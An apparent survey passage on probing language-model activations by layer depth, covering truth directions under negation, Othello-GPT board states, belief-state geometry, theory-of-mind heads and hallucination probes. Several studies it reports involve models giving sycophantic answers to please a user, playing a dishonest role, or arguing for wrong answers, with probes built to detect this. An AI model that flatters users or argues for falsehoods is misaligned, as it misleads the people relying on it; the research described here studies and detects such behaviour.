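In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, described the problem with two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements separate from false ones in the same way whether or not the sentence contains a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, the order reverses for negated sentences. Vicidomini obtains both from four averages. The difference between true and false is first computed for each kind of sentence:

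t_A = mean(plain true) − mean(plain false)

t_N = mean(negated true) − mean(negated false)

The general direction t_G is then proportional to t_A + t_N, and the polarity-dependent direction t_P is proportional to t_A − t_N. If t_G is half the sum and t_P is half the difference, then t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

This makes it possible to work out when a probe will fail. A difference-in-means probe trained on plain statements uses w = t_A. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

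w·t_N = (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe ranks negated statements correctly, on average, if the general part, t_G, is longer than the polarity-dependent part, t_P. It ranks them backwards if t_P is longer, and cannot separate true from false ones if the two are equal. Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which need not follow the formula exactly, but their measurements fit the pattern. At layer 7 (22% depth), t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 (38% depth), each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16 (50% depth), t_G accounted for more than t_P, which was declining. The same formula gives the sequence that Marks and Tegmark had seen, because t_A and t_N point in broadly opposite directions when t_P dominates, are perpendicular when t_P and t_G are equal, and align once t_G dominates.

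### One negated sentence at two depths

This makes layers disagree about negated true statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." If we simplify by treating the two shares of variance as the squared lengths of two perpendicular directions, a plain true statement scores the sum of the shares, and a negated true statement scores their difference.

| Depth | t_G share | t_P share | Paris is in France (true) | Paris is not in Australia (true) | Paris is not in France (false) |
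|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Layer 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| A later layer (illustrative shares) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

With a cut-off at zero, the layer 7 probe classifies the Australia sentence as false and the later probe classifies it as true. Both were trained on the same plain statements and classify "Paris is in France" correctly. They disagree because the training statements gave no way to tell truth from association at layer 7.

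The scores in the table are relative to the average for sentences of the same kind. In a real model, the word "not" also shifts the activations of all negated sentences, so a probe that scores every true one above every false one may still put them all on the same side of the cut-off.

The depth at which the inversion ends varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini still found the inversion at layer 14 of 28, or 50% depth. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements, so the layer contained a usable truth signal that a probe trained only on plain statements missed. The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If the two are equally long, |t_P|² was about 2.4 times |t_G|².

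Model capability may matter too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. With one layer per model, we can't tell whether stronger models represent truth more consistently at every depth or only complete the same transition earlier.

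### The two-dimensional subspace as a stage

Bürger and colleagues concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, the plane that contains t_G and t_P. This explained why probes fail on negation and suggested fixing them by training on both affirmative and negated sentences and separating the two directions. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. They found the same structure in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and called it universal.

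The universality holds across models, but not across layers. The analysis of the 8-billion-parameter Llama used layer 12. Poulis and colleagues interpret the plane as a stage in processing that comes after association has become readable and before general truth dominates, and their measurements support this for Llama-3.1-8B. The finding at layer 12 still holds, and the remedy may still be needed at other layers, as the Qwen result shows.

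The way the layer was chosen may have contributed. Bürger and colleagues, like Bao and colleagues, chose the layer where the distance between the average true and average false activation was largest relative to the spread within each class. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where this ratio peaked varied across the nine tasks. A layer chosen this way can separate true from false very well while t_P still accounts for much of the separation.

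It is also uncertain whether t_G is a single feature. A commenter on the summary suggested that it might combine truth with another property that never varied in the data, such as the language of the sentence. A direction that reversed for French sentences would look like a general truth direction in an all-English dataset, just as t_A looks like one in a dataset without negation. According to the reply, the experiments could not rule this out, but the direction also worked on unseen topics and statement types.

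### How directions at different layers compare

Poulis and colleagues also compared the probes from every pair of layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison makes sense because all layers add to the same residual stream. For the first four tasks in the table, early probes pointed in different directions, but after a sharp transition in the middle layers the probes became more similar to one another. For arithmetic and the harder counting tasks, the directions converged only weakly.

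The cosine similarity between the truth directions at two layers helps to estimate how much accuracy a probe loses when it is moved from one layer to the other, if truth is equally readable at both. Suppose the average scores of true and false statements at the new layer are three standard deviations apart along the best direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the moved probe's separation is three standard deviations multiplied by its cosine similarity with the best direction. At a cosine of 0.3, the separation is 0.9 standard deviations and AUROC falls to 0.74. At a cosine of 0, AUROC is 0.5. Vicidomini reports still lower cosines for Qwen2.5-3B, where axes fitted at two layers shortly before truth became readable had similarities of 0.049 and 0.079 with the axis at the best layer.

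Vicidomini also examined which parts of a layer build the truth direction and which disturb it. In all 14 models, at the layer where truth was most readable, the attention block's output separated true from false better than the whole residual stream did. The feed-forward blocks in the next three layers made truth harder to read. Switching them off raised AUROC after those three layers in all nine models tested, including from 0.574 to 0.785 in TinyLlama-1.1B. These scores came from a newly fitted axis, so the gain does not come only from keeping an old probe aligned.

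The feed-forward blocks do cancel some of the truth signal by writing its opposite, but this accounts for little of the loss. When Vicidomini removed only the part of their output that lay along the truth axis, AUROC recovered by just 0.014 on average. In three of the six models in this test, removing the part perpendicular to the axis made truth less readable in later layers, which suggests that those layers use some of it. These are small models, most with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the components may play different roles in larger ones.

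Cosine similarity has a weakness of its own. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found pairs of probes whose cosine was close to zero although one worked almost perfectly on the other's data. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Two probes can differ greatly in the directions with little variation without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

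cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

If two dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, the probes w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. The cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes do rank most inputs alike. In tests on different kinds of truth, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

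Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, so their comparison may exaggerate how much the early directions differ. They measured the failure on negated statements directly with AUROC, so the choice of cosine does not affect that result. The best way to check a transferred probe is also to test it directly, on labelled statements at the new layer.

### Instructions move the direction

Directions can also differ within one layer if the prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the directions from the two prompts were almost perpendicular. For arithmetic and counting, they were dissimilar in early and middle layers but became more alike in the last ones. However, four wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions.

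The change depends on the cue "Answer". When the prompt included the question but not the cue, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference, so the final token alone does not explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the model prepares a yes or no at the position after the cue, so a probe there can read the coming answer as well as the truth of the statement.

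Probes trained on bare statements were unreliable when the question was present. Their AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers for single facts and negations, and the loss was large throughout for the counting tasks. But including an instruction in both the training and test prompts could improve transfer between tasks. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to the three retrieval tasks without an instruction, but its average AUROC was 0.96 with one. Prompts of the same length that began with a meaningless sentence, or with a request to read the statement, did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

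### Preceding context

A passage before the statement can move the direction too. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models write one completion that supported a statement and one that refuted it, with and without a relevant passage. They recorded the activations just before each completion and subtracted those for the false completion from those for the true one. This gives one truth vector with the passage, v_c, and one without it, v_nc. The angle between them is

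θ = arccos(v_c·v_nc / (|v_c| |v_nc|)).

The angle was close to 90° in early layers, fell sharply in the middle and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama-3.1-8B it began to fall around layer 9 (28% depth) and was smallest near layer 15 (47%). In the two smallest models it began to fall around layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25.

The right angles in early layers don't show that context rotates an existing truth representation, because there may have been no common truth signal to rotate. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and probes on these layers were usually inaccurate. The later results are more informative. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the four models the angle for contradicting passages grew again in late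 layers. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random or irrelevant text did, while agreeing passages turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more.

Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a rising angle in late layers could reveal a conflict between a retrieved document and the model's own knowledge. The measurement fits that idea, but it doesn't show which of the two the model treats as true. Their vectors also describe a completion that the model is about to write following an instruction in the prompt, whereas Poulis and colleagues studied statements that the model had only read.

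### How many kinds of truth one direction covers

Statements about cities cover only a narrow range of truths. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and read layer 33 of 80 (41% depth). Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

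The same probes failed almost completely on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One of them concerns sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user to please them. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who favoured a particular option, and counted the answer as a sycophantic lie if the model switched to that option. This label is questionable, because a physics professor's endorsement may lead the model to revise its own estimate, in which case the new answer is not a lie. The results were the same when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or with confidence, but expert testimony can change those answers too.

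In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would score 0 on these labels, and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the user's expectation would score 1. A score near 0.5 means the probes tracked neither reliably.

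A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of both. They call this the truthfulness spectrum. In support, they report that new probes trained after erasing the general directions from the activations were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues had earlier found, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, that training on more than 40 datasets produced a direction that generalised better than training on one did.

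The joint probe, however, is better described as detecting whether a statement is "honest in this context" than whether it is factually true. To succeed on all the datasets, it has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them when the model is playing a dishonest role. Its direction must therefore combine truth with whether the context calls for true or false statements, much as t_P combines truth with negation.

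Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 because probes there transferred best among the five ordinary kinds of truth, but another layer may work better for sycophancy. In most of their models, transfer between ordinary truth and sycophancy peaked in the middle layers and again in the late ones. This transfer was also better before the models were trained as chat assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat version.

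A general direction that predicts truth well may also have little influence on what the model writes. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the computation at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's on factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

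## World states and other people's beliefs at different depths

To continue a game or story correctly, a model may need to track things the text doesn't state, such as which squares of a board are occupied or what a character who left the room still believes. Researchers have used the same kinds of probes to look for these states, and have often also edited the activations to check that the model uses the information the probes find.

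### A game board inside a move predictor

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves and included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), so memorisation does not explain the result.

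Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black or white, their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the accuracies, in per cent, at eight successive points in the residual stream, which they number from 0 to 7:

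| Point in the stream | Colour, linear probe | Colour, nonlinear probe | Ownership, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The exclusive-or also explains the gap between the two linear probes. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is moving, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is moving. A linear probe can therefore fail to read colour from a layer even when linear probes can read both ownership and turn there. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would score about 76%, close to what the linear colour probe achieved. The early failure therefore came from the choice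 of label, and adding depth could not have fixed it.

Some facts about the board become readable at earlier layers than others. After the first attention block, a probe could tell with 98.9% accuracy whether a square was empty, which depends only on whether anyone has played there. Which player owns a square depends on every capture so far, and probe accuracy for ownership kept rising until near the last layer.

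To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10 against 2.72) just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream.

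When Li and colleagues edited the fifth layer to flip a disc, a probe at the sixth showed the original colour again, probably because attention in the sixth layer drew on unedited vectors at earlier positions. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer until the change held.

Later work supports the basic finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sums up the usual account, which is that the model first updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it.

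However, Nanda and colleagues had already found that this order often reverses late in the game. For each position, they recorded the earliest layer where the probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest where the unembedding matrix gave the correct set of legal moves. From about move 30 onward, the correct moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest this happens because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule can find them. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors. The model seems to use both the board and a shortcut, so a state can affect the answer even if it is not complete before the answer appears.

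### Belief states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. In most text, the situation behind the words is uncertain, and a good predictor has to weigh several possibilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, both with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. After each new symbol x, the observer updates it to

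η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, in which the next symbol is a 0, a 1 or a random bit, and each starts with probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The probability of starting at the fixed 1 is 1/3, and the probability of starting at the random bit and getting a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first explanation is twice as likely, so the observer now gives 2/3 to "random bit next" and 1/3 to "0 next". If a 0 follows, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 (1/3 × 1) or the random bit (2/3 × 1/2), so "1 next" and "0 next" each get 1/2. If the text is "01" instead, the observer is certain that the random bit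 is next.

| Text so far | 0 next | 1 next | Random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. If the next symbol is 1, the correct prediction after "101" is an even chance of 0 or 1, while after "011" it is 0 with certainty.

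The model's last layer does not have to preserve this distinction. The model uses that layer's output only to score the next token, because attention at later positions reads the outputs of earlier layers. If the last layer gave all three cases the same vector, the model's predictions would be no worse as long as earlier layers distinguished the cases or later positions could recompute the difference from the symbols.

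Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from activations to the correct belief state. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and each of its belief states implies a different next-symbol prediction. These belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the linear map recovered that fractal from the last layer. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

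The second process emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The linear map could not recover the belief states from the last layer or any other single layer, but it could from all layers together. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31).

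This can happen if different layers keep different distinctions. In the small example, one layer might separate "01" from the other two cases and another might separate "10" from the other two, so only a probe on both layers could identify all three. A probe on all layers also has several times as many weights as a probe on one, so it can fit its training data more closely. Even so, the result shows that searching for the single best layer can miss information that the model has.

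Larger models trained on ordinary text behave differently. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The models had to infer each process from the prompt alone. Linear probes on single layers recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Scores were high by the early to middle layers and stayed high in later layers. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could explain.

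These results qualify the account of the last layer but don't refute it. Under the theory, a model can drop information that it doesn't need to predict the next token, but it doesn't have to, and a stream with thousands of dimensions may have room to keep it. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. Part of each score probably reflects a simple record of recent letters, since the probes did surprisingly well even on control sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it.

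Depth made a clearer difference when they edited the belief state. Edits after roughly the first third of the layers changed what later layers predicted. When the edit was made before that point, later layers undid it and restored the original prediction, much as in Othello-GPT, although the Gemma models did not follow this pattern. Edits in the last third changed the model's final output most reliably.

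*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on natural-looking text in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced the wording. A linear map from the residual stream recovered a noisy version of an ideal observer's beliefs about that variable, but did poorly on a control model.

### Places, dates and chemical elements

Models also represent real-world facts that the prompt doesn't supply. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict each name's latitude and longitude or its date from the name's last token. Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% depth in the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.911 for places around the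 world, 0.835 for the year in which a historical figure died and 0.746 for the dates of headlines. It was only 0.359 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones.

A probe could reach a high R² even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's position from the labels. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time during training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call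 this weak evidence that the model represents geography and the probe learns to convert it into latitude and longitude.

Numerical facts can become harder to read in later layers when the prompt does not ask for them. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) studied this in Llama models with the first 50 chemical elements. One set of prompts asked for an element's atomic number and another for its group (its column in the periodic table). For both sets, Lei and Cooper trained probes to predict the group from the prompt's last token. The probes did equally well on both sets in early and middle layers, but in late layers their accuracy fell sharply on the prompts about atomic number.

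The form of the prompt had a similar effect. After "The group of Mg is", the next token should be the number itself, whereas a model will often start its answer to "What is the group of Mg?" with "The". Late layers held much less information about the group after questions than after incomplete statements, especially in smaller models, which is consistent with the last-layer argument. A probe at 95% depth could therefore miss a fact that the model will state a few words later.

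Information about place levelled off in the Llama 2 experiment, whereas information about an element's group fell. The difference may come from the probe's position in the prompt. After a bare name, many continuations are possible and the place could matter to any of them, but the prompts about elements narrow down what comes next.

Lei and Cooper also checked that the model uses the middle-layer representation. They arranged the elements on a spiral, with one turn for each row of the periodic table, and fitted a map between the spiral and the activations. For each target element, they used the other elements to predict its activation at layer 20 of 80 (25% depth) and inserted the prediction into the model. The model then gave an atomic number within 2 of the target more than 70% of the time. Arrangements in random order worked poorly.

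### What a character believes

In a false-belief story, a character believes something that isn't true. In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees this happen in one version but not in the other. Each story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The statement has two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether Noor believes it.

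The probes read individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. Each attention block has several heads, which carry information between positions independently. In Mistral-7B, probes could predict whether the statement was true from many heads in all but the earliest layers, and were most accurate in the middle layers. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, and only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

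The labels help explain this difference. Noor believes the statement exactly when it is true if she sees the swap, and exactly when it is false if she misses the swap. Her belief is therefore the exclusive-or of "the statement is true" and "she missed the swap", so a linear probe can read her belief only from a head that carries the combined result.

In stories where Noor sees everything, the labels for the facts and for her belief are identical. A probe trained only on such stories could learn to read either, just as simple training cases cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. In most heads of Mistral-7B, it would probably read the facts, because only the facts were readable there.

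Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of selected attention heads along a direction that represented "the character believes this, and it is false". The table shows each model's accuracy on questions about beliefs before and after the shift.

| Model | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.58 |
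| DeepSeek-7B | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.38 |

Random directions made almost no difference, so this direction does influence the answers. But only Mistral-7B became much better at telling the two versions apart. In DeepSeek-7B, the edit mostly moved answers towards the outdated state, whether or not the character had seen the change.

Later research supports the middle layers as the best place to read beliefs. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that, in a model that answers questions about videos, the attention heads most sensitive to people's beliefs and goals were in the middle layers, and the signal weakened in later layers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, representations of other people's beliefs vary even with prompt changes that should not matter, while those of the facts are fairly stable.

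### How the model retrieves the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole computation that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, uses to track characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. They copied activations between stories and recorded the layers at which this changed the answer as predicted.

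The model first marks each character and object by its order of appearance, at layers 20 to 34 (25% to 43% depth). At layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink contains the marks of its character and object. From layer 34 to layer 52 (43% to 65% depth), the last token of the prompt contains a pointer that effectively means "the first drink" or "the second drink". The model doesn't use the pointer to fetch the word itself until layers 52 to 56.

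An experiment with two stories revealed the pointer. In the original story the answer was "coffee", the second drink, and in the other it was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the other story into the original. After layer 56 this changed the answer to "tea", so the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52 it changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was the right answer in neither story. At those layers the vector therefore pointed to the first drink in whichever story it was placed. A lens or probe that looks for the word "coffee" at 55% depth could find nothing at the last token, even though the model's answer is already determined.

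When a sentence says that one character can see the other, the model also marks this relation at layers 10 to 23 and uses it at layers 24 to 31 to include what the second character did in what the first believes. The experiments used 80 short, uniform stories about which the model answered questions correctly, so they provide little evidence about how the process fails.

### Beliefs, photographs and program variables

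*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tests whether models have mechanisms specifically for representing other people's beliefs, as these findings might suggest. The tests were run mainly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before the owner drives it to Juniper Lane. A matched story replaces Alice with a photograph taken before the move. In a third task, written in Python, one variable is either a copy of a list, which keeps its old value when the list changes, or another name for the same list, which changes with it.

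Two largely separate groups of heads mattered. Heads at layers 29 to 35 (60% to 73% depth) responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy had diverged from the current state, and heads at layers 36 to 46 (75% to 96%) retrieved the old or the new value. The effects of individual heads in the first group correlated at 0.87 between the belief and code tasks and at 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks.

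Directions computed from one task also worked on another. On questions about Alice's belief, a direction from the photograph stories shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 for a direction from belief stories, and one from code shifted it by 15.6. Transfer the other way was weaker. On photograph questions, the code direction had only 23% of the effect of the photograph direction.

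In the earlier probes, then, a head that separates Noor's belief from the facts may be detecting only that some record is out of date, whether or not a mind is involved. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding mechanisms in models, reports separate heads for a model's own beliefs and for those it attributes to others. It reports that when one group fails, another person's belief distorts the model's factual answers, and when the other fails, the facts override that person's belief. The two results are compatible if the heads for attributed beliefs also handle photographs and copied variables. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs, and their stories offered only two possible locations. They also note that the shared divergence direction need not be the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

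## Which depth gives the most accurate reading

Probes on middle and late layers usually do better than probes on early ones, but studies place the best layer anywhere from 9% to 89% depth. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and tasks. The rest comes from which token the probe reads, which depths the researchers tried, and chance when the probes are weak.

### Measured optima

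In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two versions that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. A probe on the last token of each argument predicted whether the model had argued for a wrong answer. The probe's accuracy was close to chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then declined slightly.

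Most of the other measurements concern hallucinations, meaning wrong or unsupported answers, whether or not the model represents them as false. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models texts containing either a correct or a hallucinated answer and trained a probe at every layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested six depths of Llama-3.3-70B on the question sets TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and HaluBench, which covers several subject areas.

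Some probes predict whether the model's own answer is wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reads the vector just before the answer to each of 500 trivia questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) reads the same position and the second-to-last token of the finished text. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) looks for false claims that probes on two different models both classify as true.

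| Study | Models | What the probe predicts | Token | Best depth | Gain over other depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek versions, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | The model argued for a wrong answer | Last | About 67% | Accuracy of 80% to 90% in the better models, about 50% in early layers |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | A given answer is hallucinated | Last | 38–44%, 44–50% and 64% | AUROC 0.952; 0.941 at 50% depth, 0.918 at the last layer |
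| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.3-70B | An answer is false | Average over the answer | 80% | 0.718; 0.611 at 20% depth, 0.711 at 85% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench | Llama-3.3-70B | An answer is hallucinated | Average over the answer | 85% | 0.898; 0.741 at 20% depth, 0.895 at 80% |
| Roy and colleagues | Seven models, 117 million to 7 billion parameters | The coming answer will be wrong | Just before the answer | 9% to 85% | Weak throughout (AUROC 0.48 to 0.66) |
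| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters | The model's answer is wrong | Just before the answer | 68%, 69% and 83% | – |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | The same | The same | Second to last | 68%, 69% and 89% | – |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Nine models | A claim that two models' probes accept is false | Last | 50%, 75% and 100% about equal | 0.024 over the last layer in one comparison of twelve |

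Depth made the largest difference to AUROC on HaluBench, where AUROC rose by 0.121 between 20% and 60% depth but by only 0.036 between 60% and 85%. The test went no deeper than 85%, so the peak may be deeper still. Part of the signal is also in the wording of the answers, since a control score that compared only their text reached 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than the probe's score at 20% depth.

Choosing a good layer does not make a probe accurate on every dataset. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.46 from a single-layer probe and 0.47 from one that used four layers between 60% and 85% depth.

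### Why the optima differ

Comparisons within one study are the most informative because they change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues used the same texts and token position for all three models, but the best layer still depended on the model. It was 12 to 14 of 32 in Llama, 14 to 16 of 32 in Mistral and 18 of 28 in Qwen. Switching datasets within a model moved the best layer by at most two.

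Mrykhin and Malykh found a larger effect of the task. For readings taken near the end of the finished answer, the median best depth was 68% for trivia, 69% for school mathematics and 89% for medical exam questions. Mathematics peaked at almost the same depth as trivia, although harder reasoning became readable later for the arithmetic statements of Poulis and colleagues. The medical result is less certain, because the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of only 0.514 on those questions.

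The reading position had a smaller effect on the best depth. For trivia, the best depth was 58% just before the answer and 68% near the answer's end. Between the same two positions, it moved from 83% to 89% for medical questions and stayed at 69% for mathematics.

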